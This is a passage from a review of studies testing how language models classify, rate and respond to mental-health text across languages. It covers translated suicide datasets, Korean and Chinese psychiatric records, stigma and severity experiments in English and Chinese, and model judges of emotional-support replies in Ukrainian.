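The paper describes GPT-4o's fall from 0.94 to 0.87 in Portuguese as minimal, yet its score fell by the same amount in Spanish, from 0.84 to 0.77. On a measure of how well the round-trip translation preserved meaning, where 1 would be a perfect match, Portuguese scored 0.86 and Spanish only 0.36. If bad translation caused the losses, scores should have fallen far more in Spanish than in Portuguese.

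The regularity is hard to explain, because chance alone should make the losses differ by a few hundredths between datasets of such different sizes and difficulty. In Bengali, each of the seven models has the same score with five examples as with step-by-step prompts. The text says Claude's Bengali score rose from 0.84 to 0.85, but the tables show a fall from 0.91 to 0.85. At least some of these oddities look like mistakes in preparing the tables. Until someone repeats the experiment, it supports at most the weak conclusion that translating posts twice lowers scores, and probably lowers them more for weaker models.

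This test could not show whether a chatbot should work through English, even if its figures were accurate. The models read Thai or Arabic text that had been translated twice, so they were exposed to errors from both translations without the benefit of working in English.

### English posts in seven languages

An older study avoided the problem of unlike datasets by using the same posts throughout. Skianis, Pavlopoulos and Doğruöz (2024), in *Severity Prediction in Mental Health*, had a language model translate labelled English posts into six other languages, and kept the English labels. One of their datasets consists of 1,300 tweets in three classes: not suicidal, suicidal ideation and potential suicide attempt. Because the researchers report recall for each class, one can calculate how often a model failed to put a tweet from the most serious class where it belonged:

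| Language | GPT-3.5: average F1 | GPT-3.5: miss rate, potential attempt | GPT-4o-mini: average F1 | GPT-4o-mini: miss rate, potential attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.56 | 64% | 0.59 | 39% |
| French | 0.51 | 53% | 0.64 | 40% |
| Portuguese | 0.51 | 59% | 0.57 | 59% |
| German | 0.47 | 69% | 0.55 | 62% |
| Greek | 0.55 | 53% | 0.66 | 27% |
| Finnish | 0.45 | 61% | 0.55 | 49% |
| Turkish | 0.35 | 96% | 0.56 | 55% |

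GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same average F1 in English and German, but it missed 39% of the potential attempts in English and 62% in German. The gaps don't follow the amount of text available in each language, since results were best in Greek and worst in German. On a second dataset, of Reddit posts labelled with four levels of depression, both models scored badly in every language. GPT-4o-mini had an average F1 of 0.27 in English and between 0.21 and 0.27 in the other languages.

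These miss rates should be read with some caution. They include tweets that the model placed in the milder class of suicidal ideation, and a real tool might still have flagged those tweets. Nobody checked the translations by hand. When a model's answer contained no recognisable label, the researchers counted it as "not suicidal", so a model that answered in the wrong format in Turkish would appear to have missed a suicidal person.

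The prompt mattered at least as much as the language. Adding one example per class cut GPT-3.5's miss rate for potential attempts in Greek from 53% to 1%, but the model had become useless because it now put almost every tweet in the most serious class, including nearly all of the harmless ones. In English, the same change raised the miss rate from 64% to 74%. A gap between languages measured with one prompt may therefore shrink, grow or reverse with another.

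### Age and gender

Speakers of two languages in a study may also differ in age, gender and illness, and a model may respond to those differences rather than to language. Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, examined this with recordings from people with a history of depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam. The participants talked about something they were looking forward to in the coming week and filled in a depression questionnaire. Their answers provided the labels, a better basis than a stranger's reading of a tweet. The researchers transcribed the recordings automatically and used seven older models, including BERT, GPT-2 and an early Llama, to separate speakers with many symptoms from those with few.

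The results were modest. The researchers scored each model by averaging its recall for the two groups, a measure on which guessing gives 50%. The mean score across the seven models was 62% in English, 68% in Spanish and 61% in Dutch. When the researchers selected recordings so that age and gender were evenly represented, the means fell to 58%, 57% and 55%, and the Spanish lead disappeared.

One possible reason is that women made up 69% of the Spanish recordings with many symptoms and only 54% of those with few, while in English and Dutch the two groups had almost equal shares of women. Many Spanish adjectives reveal the speaker's gender, so the models may have partly learned to recognise women. Chance could also explain much of the result. Each experiment used 208 recordings and kept about 31 for the final test, so one extra mistake changed the score by about three points.

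Balancing for gender alone made no significant difference to any model, but balancing for age alone made a significant difference to one, and balancing for both made a significant difference to six. MentalBERT, which was trained on Reddit posts, did well with the youngest speakers, and its scores for men and women differed by about 20 points. A comparison of two languages that doesn't account for speakers' age and gender may therefore mistake the effects of those factors for differences between the languages.

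### From a labelled post to a conversation

None of these tests required the model to reply to anyone. A model that labels a post correctly may still reply coldly, give a helpline number from the wrong country or misunderstand the person's next message. A chatbot can also ask what someone means, but a test that requires an immediate label rewards guessing instead.

Scoring against these labels can also count a sensible reaction as an error. In *Leveraging LLMs for Translating and Classifying Mental Health Data* (Skianis, Doğruöz and Pavlopoulos, 2024), one Reddit user describes panicking and ending up in the emergency room again. The correct label is "minimal" depression, because the post is about panic. GPT-3.5 rated it severe in English and moderate in Greek. Both answers count as errors, although a support tool would be right to take the post seriously.

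Collecting posts by keyword leaves out the hardest cases. Every tweet in the suicide dataset that Skianis and colleagues translated contained the word "suicide" before translation, so recall on these tweets is weak evidence of how well a model detects posts that hint at suicide without naming it.

The models are also old. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash have had several generations of successors, which may have narrower gaps. Testing the newer models on the same datasets would only partly settle this, because some of the posts and their labels have been public since 2019 or 2020 and may be in the training data. Some evidence suggests that labelling is no longer the main difficulty. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and Hanafy, 2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a range of psychiatric tasks, and found the largest shortcomings in consistency and safety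 when a case continued over several turns or required a treatment plan.

### Psychiatric records in Korean and Chinese

Researchers can test clinical assistants on hospital records, using the psychiatrist's diagnosis as the correct answer. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used 200 notes from first psychiatric interviews in a Korean emergency department, 50 each from patients with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety. They chose a small open model with 7 billion parameters that runs on an ordinary processor, so a hospital could keep the records on its own machines. The model translated each note into English. It then read both versions, listed five clues for each and named the two most likely of the four diagnoses.

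The model's first choice of diagnosis was right for 59% of the Korean notes and 74.5% of the English translations. In Korean, 30.2% of the clues contained something that was not in the note, compared with 13.4% in English. But the correct diagnosis was among the model's top two choices in 90% of cases in Korean and 89.5% in English.

The equal result is less reassuring than it looks, because naming two of the four possible diagnoses at random would succeed half the time, and because the model overdiagnosed bipolar disorder in Korean. It put bipolar disorder first for 119 of the 200 patients, though only 50 had it, and in its top two for 180. It therefore caught 47 of the 50 real cases in Korean, compared with 34 in English, but it also put bipolar disorder first for 24 of the 50 patients with depression and 29 of the 50 with anxiety. A psychiatrist who considers both suggestions loses little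 by working in Korean, but a doctor who looks only at the first could start a depressed patient on treatment for the wrong illness.

The study is the most direct evidence so far on translating text into English before giving it to a model, and for this model translation clearly helped. The reviewers found about two translation errors per 250 words, such as "grandmother" for "mother", and judged that none would have changed a diagnosis. The model did better in English even on the notes with the most errors. It also did better in English (46.1% correct) than in Korean (32.2%) on 115 psychiatry questions from the Korean medical licensing examination.

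However, psychiatry residents had written these notes in standard clinical language, which is much easier to translate than a patient's own words. Kim and colleagues point out that the translation may have made the task easier by turning idioms into more explicit English. They also mention that *hwabyung*, a Korean term for an illness of suppressed anger with heat and tightness in the chest, has no direct equivalent in Western diagnosis. The model was also small and dated from the start, so the size of the gap should not be applied to the leading chatbots.

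Larger models do reasonably well with records in Chinese. In *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients from six Chinese psychiatric centres. GPT-4 named the exact discharge diagnosis in 71.7% of cases, GLM-4-Plus in 69.3% and GPT-3.5 in 68.8%. GLM-4-Plus had no overall advantage, although its Chinese developer optimised it for Chinese. Accuracy varied more with patients' age than with the choice of model. GPT-4 was right for 61% of adolescents and 78.9% of patients aged 60 or over.

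The 71.7% result is hard to judge because the researchers did not test the models on the same notes in English or compare them with psychiatrists. It may also be too high, because some notes mentioned lithium or clozapine, which strongly suggest a particular diagnosis, so a model could have inferred the answer from the prescription.

In general medicine, the gap between languages seems to depend on how standardised the input is. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports similar results in ten languages across 4,917 cases, but the researchers generated those cases from a fixed vocabulary of symptoms and a template for each language. *Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning* used examination questions and found that models did worse in several languages with less available text, especially when a question used culturally specific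 terms, although they did not always do best in English. Psychiatry is one of the harder cases because so much of the evidence is in the patient's own words.

### Interviews in the patient's own words

Few researchers have tested models on what patients say in languages other than English. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* reports an encouraging result from a model that rated the symptoms of people at risk of schizophrenia from interview transcripts. When the prompt was in English and the transcripts were mostly in Spanish or Korean, the model's total scores correlated with the clinicians' at 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers judged this comparable to its performance in English. This correlation is moderate, so the model could help to follow a group of patients but would often be wrong about an individual.

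The model usually explained its scores in English, even when it quoted the patient in the original language. For 9 of 57 Spanish transcripts, it wrote the whole explanation in Spanish. A clinician who reads only English would have needed help to check those explanations.

*Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* describes a more demanding test, based on interviews with 101 Korean adults in cancer care. Specialists rated 39 items during each interview, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the same items using Korean instructions. Clinicians also reviewed disagreements about whether a symptom was present and sorted them into ambiguous cases and definite errors, which matters in any language because human raters can also be wrong.

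### Writing notes and interpreting

Besides diagnosis, clinicians use these tools as scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the clinical note. Scribes are spreading quickly, but *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of them, found that most evaluations had covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward appointments. Testing a scribe in every language it supports is difficult. Singapore General Hospital built one for five languages, but during the five months that *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* covers, the researchers observed appointments in English, Mandarin and Malay, and none in Tamil or Cantonese.

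*Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* compared psychiatric notes written in Japanese by doctors and by models, with no translation at any stage. It used two deliberately simple cases and assessed style, so it cannot show whether the models left out anything important.

AI scribes can also copy an interpreter's mistakes into clinical notes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five medical appointments between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician, in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. Two commercial scribes processed the recordings, which contained the Spanish original as well as the faulty English. One scribe carried 11 of the 20 mistakes into its notes, and the other carried 12. They repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, compared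 with 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician's.

In one scene, the patient mentioned poor hearing and a ringing in one ear, but the interpreter passed on only the ringing. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". The scenes came from primary care, but a psychiatric note could be falsely reassuring in the same way if an interpreter left out a remark about wanting to die. The scribe with explicit support for Spanish recovered two symptoms that the interpreter had dropped, which suggests that such tools could one day catch interpreters' mistakes.

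Software can also replace the interpreter. *Evaluating LingualAI* compared a real-time translation tool with certified medical interpreters in general medicine. The tool was not meaningfully worse at conveying meaning and medical terms, but the interpreters did better on fluency, tone and cultural appropriateness. In psychiatry, those qualities affect whether patients talk at all. *Exploring the use of translation technologies to overcome language barriers* interviewed people in several countries, and many participants called translation tools impersonal or emotionally inadequate, particularly for people in distress or disclosing trauma. The delay before each translation also separated the words from the facial expression that went with them.

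*The Use of Automated Machine Translation to Translate Figurative Language* analysed interviews with six Spanish-speaking patients. Each patient spoke once to an English-speaking psychiatrist through a human interpreter and once to a Spanish-speaking interviewer, and software later translated the second interview. Patients spoke faster and used more figurative language with the Spanish-speaking interviewer, presumably because the interviewer understood them. The software therefore had harder material to translate than the human interpreters did. Neither this study nor Mösko's report of critical errors in Google Translate's Arabic shows how often an app misleads a clinician during a live psychiatric appointment. *Managing Communication Challenges in Mental Health Care by Using Mobile Translation Apps* sets out a plan to study such apps in simulated appointments.

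## The same message in two languages: paired-prompt experiments

Most tests on labelled text use different posts in each language, so a difference in scores may come from the posts. In a paired-prompt experiment, researchers rule this out by writing one message in two languages, giving the model the same instruction in each and comparing the two answers item by item. Skianis and colleagues also translated posts but compared only the totals for each language.

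A model can have similar total scores in two languages even if it gets different items right in each. Items it answers the same way in both languages show no effect of language, so the comparison depends on the discordant pairs, which the model gets right in only one language. If language made no difference, these would split about evenly. In one test below, GPT-4o was right only in English on 38 items and only in Chinese on 21. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

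### Stigma questionnaires in English and Chinese

Xu and Hu (2026) ran the most detailed experiment of this kind in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They chose English and Chinese because both have plenty of training text, so any difference in results is less likely to come from a model being less capable in one language.

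They began with questionnaires that psychologists use to measure stigma towards mental illness. The model read one statement at a time and picked a number for its "personal opinion". Xu and Hu asked each statement 100 times in each language, always in a fresh conversation. Higher scores mean more stigma:

| What the statements cover | Scale | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
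|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What most people think of former patients | 1–7 | 3.65 | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Own view of people with mental illness | 1–7 | 4.39 | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.53 |
| Reactions to people in short stories | 1–5 | 2.61 | 2.92 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| What most people think of depression | 1–6 | 2.21 | 2.73 | 3.00 | 3.14 |
| Own view of depression | 1–6 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.44 |
| Shame at seeking help (self-stigma) | 1–5 | 2.33 | 2.86 | 2.20 | 2.41 |
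| Attitudes of health professionals | 1–5 | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.56 |

Scores were higher in Chinese in every case except one. When asked what most people think of former patients, Qwen3 gave the same average in both languages. The largest effect was in GPT-4o's self-stigma, measured with statements about feeling inadequate or inferior for seeing a therapist. Its average rose from 2.33 in English to 2.86 in Chinese, a gap 1.09 times the typical spread of the answers, which psychologists would call a large effect. Qwen3's gap on the same measure was 0.27 times the spread.

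Even 2.86 is below the midpoint of a five-point scale, so GPT-4o's answers in Chinese still leaned towards rejecting these statements, though less firmly. The choice of model could also matter more than the language. Qwen3's answers showed more stigma about depression in English (2.00) than GPT-4o's did in Chinese (1.55).

The significance tests seem to treat every repetition as a separate observation. This overstates the evidence, because at the setting Xu and Hu used, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so asking 28 questions 100 times yields little more information than asking them once. GPT-4o's difference of 0.05 on the second row counted as significant, but it reversed when they repeated the test with more randomness in the answers. The self-stigma gap stayed the same size (2.32 and 2.85).

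### Detecting stigma in a conversation

Questionnaire scores would matter more if the models also made different decisions in the two languages. Xu and Hu therefore asked both models whether conversations contained stigma towards mental illness. The conversations came from *What is Stigma Attributed to?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which a chatbot interviewed 684 native English speakers about Avery, a fictional person with depression. One participant said they would rent a home to Avery but would have to think harder about sharing one. This counts as stigma under the study's labels, but GPT-4o missed it even in English.

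Xu and Hu translated the conversations into Chinese with DeepL, used another model to check that the meaning matched, and inspected a sample by hand. They ran each conversation 30 times and took the majority answer:

| | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.7% | 71.7% | 76.9% | 72.2% |
| Precision | 94.3% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
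| Recall | 46.6% | 42.8% | 54.7% | 44.1% |

These figures imply a test set of about 830 conversations, about 390 of them stigmatising. GPT-4o missed about 207 of the stigmatising conversations in English and 222 in Chinese. That is more than half in each language, so it would be a poor filter for stigmatising remarks on a forum even if it did as well in Chinese as in English. The gap between languages was larger for Qwen3, which missed about 41 more conversations in Chinese than in English.

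Results on this task cannot show whether Chinese prompts made the models more cautious about flagging stigma or worse at understanding subtle remarks. Xu and Hu conclude that the models were more cautious, because precision barely changed. But a model that understood subtle remarks less well in Chinese would produce the same figures, since it would flag only the obvious cases and usually be right about those.

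It also gives little evidence that questionnaire answers predict what a model does. GPT-4o's answers shifted more than Qwen3's on five of the seven measures, yet Qwen3's recall fell nearly three times as much. Two models are too few to be sure, but a developer should not use a stigma questionnaire as a substitute for testing the task itself.

### Signed error and the severity of depression

In the last task, the models sorted about 1,000 social media posts into four levels of depression: minimal, mild, moderate and severe. Accuracy was low and differed little between languages. GPT-4o was right on 44.6% of posts in English and 43.3% in Chinese, and Qwen3 on 44.7% and 41.7%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

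To measure whether a model rates posts as too severe or too mild, which accuracy does not show, Xu and Hu calculated a signed error. They numbered the severity levels from 0 to 3 and subtracted the labelled level from the model's level. If a model rates both a severe post (3) and a mild post (1) as moderate (2), its signed errors are −1 and +1. These average to zero, although both ratings are wrong.

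Underestimates do more harm than overestimates, so the harm does not cancel out even when there are equal numbers of each. Under the prompt's definitions, "severe" covered posts with clear suicidal thoughts, a plan or recent self-harm, among other signs, and "moderate" covered passive suicidal thoughts without a plan. If a tool rates someone with a plan as moderate, it may never show them a crisis line. If it overrates a mild post, the person will probably get a question or a leaflet they didn't need. Overestimates can do more harm than that, especially if they trigger an alert to someone else.

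| | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | +0.29 | +0.21 | +0.49 | +0.45 |
| Posts rated too high | 36.9% | 35.0% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Posts rated too low | 18.5% | 21.7% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Mean size of error, in levels | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Both models underrated the severity of about three more posts per hundred in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o underrated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English, while Qwen3 underrated 46 and 17. The shift toward lower ratings was strongest for posts labeled moderate or severe, where underrating does the most harm.

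The models' errors were slightly larger on average in Chinese, although the mean signed error was closer to zero. They overrated severity in both languages, but in Chinese, underestimates for seriously ill people offset more of the overestimates.

GPT-4o's results are better evidence of a real shift in judgement than Qwen3's. Weaker comprehension should cause more errors in both directions, but GPT-4o overrated fewer posts in Chinese than in English (19 only in Chinese, 38 only in English). Qwen3 overrated 36 posts only in Chinese and 36 only in English, so weaker comprehension could explain part of its result.

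### Translated items and English labels

A paired experiment assumes that the two versions are equivalent. To test this, Xu and Hu repeated the severity task with Google's translations instead of DeepL's, using fewer runs. Qwen3's gap remained, with 33 posts underrated only in Chinese and 10 only in English. GPT-4o's counts fell to 24 and 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although its ratings were still lower in Chinese on average. Some of GPT-4o's original gap therefore probably came from DeepL's wording.

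The prompt had an even larger effect. In the stigma task, Xu and Hu had told the models to act as competent annotators. Without that instruction, GPT-4o's gap in recall between English and Chinese grew from 3.9 points to 13.6. The direction of the gap stayed the same in these checks, but its size depends heavily on the set-up, so 3.9 points is not a reliable general estimate of how much recall GPT-4o loses in Chinese.

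The labels are a further difficulty, because people assigned them to English text. Two research assistants labelled the stigma conversations for a team in Singapore. The severity posts come from a collection that *HelaDepDet 2.0* (Priyadarshana, Liang and Piumarta, 2023) describes as a merger of two smaller public ones. One of these was probably DEPTWEET, a set of English tweets. Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) used trained crowdworkers fluent in English to label each tweet, and measured their agreement at 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and at 0.27 for mild depression. The other was probably DepSeverity, a set of Reddit posts in which *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found identical text labelled both "minimum" and "severe". Only 3 of the 56 severe posts in that paper's test set mentioned self-harm.

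Poor labels cannot create a language gap, because both versions of a post share the same label. They do make it harder to tell which rating is wrong. If a label overstates the writer's depression, the lower Chinese rating is more accurate, even though the experiment counts it as an underestimate. There is therefore good evidence that these two models rate the same post as less severe in Chinese, but it is less certain how many of those ratings are mistakes.

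### Invented patients with a new nationality

Researchers who lack real conversations in a language sometimes have a model play the patient. Xu and Abdullah tested a way to do this by taking 12 English descriptions of fictional patients, each with a score on a standard depression questionnaire, and changing only the nationality and language. This produced American, Chinese, Bangladeshi and Indian versions of every patient, who spoke English, Mandarin, Bengali and Hindi respectively. GPT-4o-mini, as the therapist, held five short interviews with each version. GPT-4o-mini and other models then read the interviews of two patients at a time and decided which patient was more depressed.

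If the severity levels had survived the change of language, the judges should have ranked the 66 possible pairs equally well in all four. These are the percentages they got right, leaving out ties:

| Judge | English | Bengali | Hindi | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5 | 92.4 | 87.9 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.8 | 90.9 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 98.2 | 63.3 | 67.2 | 84.6 |
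| Qwen3 (8B) | 89.4 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 84.1 | 45.5 | 65.4 | 75.8 |

The smaller judges also made worse mistakes. Llama confused patients from different severity bands in 4 of its 10 errors in English and 23 of its 30 errors in Bengali.

Xu and Abdullah suggest several reasons for the drift. People with the same questionnaire score may describe depression differently in different cultures, and the English descriptions don't cover these differences. A model may also attach emotional stereotypes to a nationality, in which case changing one word alters more than the language. The simulated therapist may have probed less deeply in some languages, but nobody checked this.

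Xu and Abdullah also conclude that the non-English interviews had lost some of their clinical signal, but the table suggests that most of the loss came from the judges. All five judges read the same interviews, and GPT-4o-mini ranked 92% of the Bengali pairs correctly, so the order of severity was still detectable. Llama did no better than chance because it failed to detect that order. The interviews can account for little more than the smaller drop among the two strong judges, which for GPT-4o-mini in Mandarin was six pairs out of 66. Xu and Abdullah ran no significance tests and had no clinician or native speaker read the interviews. Anyone using such patients to test a Bengali chatbot would need to do both.

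### Advice in Korean and advice from a "native Korean speaker"

Another shortcut is to stay in English and tell the model to answer as a native speaker of another language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compares this with having the model write in that language. Won and Hu translated 600 questions about friends, family, partners and work from an English-language advice forum into 12 languages. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are much newer than the models Xu and Hu tested, although GPT-4o was also among the eight.

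One question was about a boyfriend who answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When it wrote in English with the persona of a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility and stop defending himself. Across all the questions, the persona's advice contained more warm and positive words but was less concrete, less attentive to the other person's feelings and less helpful for planning what to do.

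Won and Hu also made the models choose one of three courses of action:

| | Plain English | English, as a native speaker | The language itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the person or an authority | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Take a less direct route | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| Step back | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

Compared with plain English prompts, adding the persona changed the share of confrontation only about a third as much as changing the language did. Sakai and colleagues similarly found that English prompts with a national persona rarely produced the symptom pattern expected for that country. A developer who tests a Korean service by asking a model in English to play a Korean will mostly be testing the English service.

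Translation might have softened some of the questions. Only 139 of the 600 Japanese translations met a strict standard of similarity to the original, compared with 463 of the Spanish ones. When Won and Hu kept only translations that met that standard, the difference in confrontation had the same direction as before in every language, and the persona was still more confrontational in most of them. They did not ask speakers of those languages which advice was better, and they warn that the differences describe the models and are not evidence about real communities.

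### Bias or adaptation to local norms

Xu and Hu leave open whether a shift like the one they found is harmful, culturally meaningful or both.

There is a good case for adaptation, because the language of a message is a clue to where its writer lives, and a therapist would take that into account. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT's answers placed more weight on relationships and context in Chinese than in English, as cultural psychologists would expect of people. Two of the questionnaire measures are about what most people think. Xu and Hu cite research that finds more stigma towards mental illness in East Asian settings, so a higher score in Chinese on these measures may be accurate. Someone in Chengdu deciding whether to tell an employer about their depression would be badly served by an assurance that most people won't mind. Similarly, advice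 to avoid a confrontation may be wise where openly challenging a father-in-law would split a family.

One reason to see these shifts as bias is that they follow real norms only loosely. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 eight tasks on which East Asians and North Americans tend to differ. When the models explained why a colleague was always late, the difference between languages matched the human pattern. When they described pictures, they mentioned more background detail in English than in Chinese, the reverse of the human pattern. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, also dispute Lu and colleagues' result.

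Cultural explanations are also easy to invent after seeing the results. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude received the same request for emotional support in six languages and named a specific crisis line only in German. The paper links this to German trust in institutions. But Italy and Spain have crisis lines too, and a number would have been just as useful to a distressed Italian. Even a real cultural norm may be a bad one for a support tool to follow, since treating shame about needing therapy as reasonable does not help the person who feels it.

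Cultural differences do not seem to justify the lower severity ratings in Chinese. Xu and Hu cite evidence that people in China more often express depression through bodily complaints. If so, an explicit statement of hopelessness is more unusual in Chinese and should worry a reader more, yet the models rated it as less severe. A suicide plan is also severe in either language, and the models had the same definitions of the four severity levels in both.

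Adaptation is therefore a plausible explanation for differences between languages when a model describes what other people think or advises on how to deal with them, but a poor one when it judges how ill somebody is. Developers should treat a lower severity rating in one language as an error unless clinicians who speak that language disagree.

Bilingual clinicians could settle much of this by rating both versions of each post without seeing the labels. If they too rated the Chinese version lower, the translation would be the likely cause. Researchers could also start with posts written in Chinese and translate them into English. The models should rate the English copies lower if translation weakens expressions of distress, and the Chinese originals lower if the language itself reduces the ratings.

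## Ratings of emotional support in different languages

Emotional support is harder to score than a severity rating because there is no single correct reply to, for example, someone who has fled their home town and cannot sleep. Researchers therefore have someone read each reply and rate it, usually from 1 to 5, on qualities such as empathy, clarity and cultural fit.

### Who scores the replies

Native speakers notice wording that sounds translated and clinicians notice advice that could do harm, but in many languages people who can do both are hard to find, and the work is slow. Many researchers therefore use a model judge, an LLM that scores another LLM's replies. Model judges are fast and cheap, but one trained mostly on English text may fail to detect the faults that the other model makes in Ukrainian or Bengali.

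Researchers check a judge by having people score some of the same replies. They look at whether the judge and the people rank the replies in the same order, and whether the judge's scores are too high or too low on average. A comparison between two languages can still be fair if the judge scores every reply one point too high, but not if it scores replies too high in only one language.

### English and Ukrainian replies in SPLIT

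While running a support bot on the messaging app Telegram, Chorna (2026), in *SPLIT*, noticed that its English and Ukrainian replies differed in quality, and built a test to measure the difference. GPT-4o wrote 500 prompts in both languages, 100 each on stress, panic, loneliness, internal displacement and tension. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini-2.5-Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B answered every prompt in each language, which produced 3,000 replies. A native Ukrainian speaker with advanced English then scored a random 300 of them on three scales from 1 to 5. The average scores, from English to Ukrainian, were:

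| Model | Empathy | Naturalness | Cultural grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.14 → 3.56 | 3.44 → 3.44 | 3.54 → 3.74 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.44 → 2.72 | 3.56 → 2.70 | 3.70 → 2.50 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 3.70 → 2.58 | 3.92 → 2.16 | 3.26 → 2.16 |

LLaMA had the largest fall, losing 1.76 points for naturalness. On this scale, a reply rated 4 uses natural idioms and offers meaningful reassurance, while a reply rated 2 is slightly robotic and relies on generic phrases. LLaMA's Ukrainian was often too formal, with clichés that sounded translated. Gemini tended to give heavily structured, defensive reassurance, and its rating for cultural grounding fell by 1.2 points.

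The models' ranking, averaged over the three scales, also reversed, with LLaMA falling from first in English to last in Ukrainian and DeepSeek rising from last to first. A charity that used the English scores to choose a model for Ukrainian refugees would have picked the one rated lowest in Ukrainian.

Chorna suggests that DeepSeek did well partly because its design passes each piece of text through only some specialised parts of the model. But Gemini has a similar design, and its scores fell on all three scales. Differences in training text seem at least as likely to explain DeepSeek's results.

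The main weakness of these results is their reliance on one person's judgement of what appear to be 50 replies per model in each language. A native speaker of Ukrainian probably notices awkward phrasing more readily in Ukrainian than in English, which would exaggerate the gap. That bias could not easily explain why two models' ratings fell sharply and the third's did not. The prompts are also a problem, because a model wrote them and the Ukrainian speaker who checked them read only 75. Displaced people may write quite differently. Newer versions of these models may do better.

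### A jury that was more lenient in Ukrainian

Chorna also had three model judges (GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5) score all 3,000 replies, and averaged their scores. The table compares this jury with the human rater. A correlation of 0 would mean their scores were unrelated, and a positive error means the jury scored higher than the human rater. The errors for each language come from the averages for the three models, so they do not exactly match the overall error, which covers only the 300 replies that the human rater read.

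| Scale | Correlation | Error overall | Error in English | Error in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.20 | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Naturalness | 0.15 | +0.51 | +0.05 | +1.06 |
| Cultural grounding | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.80 | +0.62 |

The jury's overall error for cultural grounding is small only because it scored English replies much too low and Ukrainian replies much too high, and the two errors nearly cancel out. Its cultural grounding scores were 0.58 to 0.85 points higher in Ukrainian than in English for all three models, whereas the human rater's scores were more than a point lower for two of them. The jury also overrated naturalness, almost entirely in the Ukrainian replies. A developer who relied on this jury would have concluded that the models wrote slightly more naturally in Ukrainian than in English.

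The jury and the human rater may have interpreted cultural grounding differently. The scale measures whether a reply takes account of the user's language and background, and an English prompt gives few clues about either. The jury may have marked English replies down for lacking local detail and credited Ukrainian replies simply for being in Ukrainian.

### Where model judges agree with clinicians

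The most thorough check of model judges in mental health is in English. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) compared scores from four judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with scores from human experts on seven qualities of a reply. For each of 1,000 messages, three experts with psychiatric training scored nine replies from models and one from a person, without knowing who had written which. The comparison left out each judge's scores for its own replies.

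The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four judges. Consistency measures how closely a judge's ranking of the models matched the experts' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Quality | Consistency | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
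| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges were good at ranking models by how much practical guidance and information they gave. They overrated empathy the most. GPT-4o, for example, gave an average of 4.78 where the experts gave 3.96. The consistency figures for empathy are also uncertain because they are based on only nine models. Claude's was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96.

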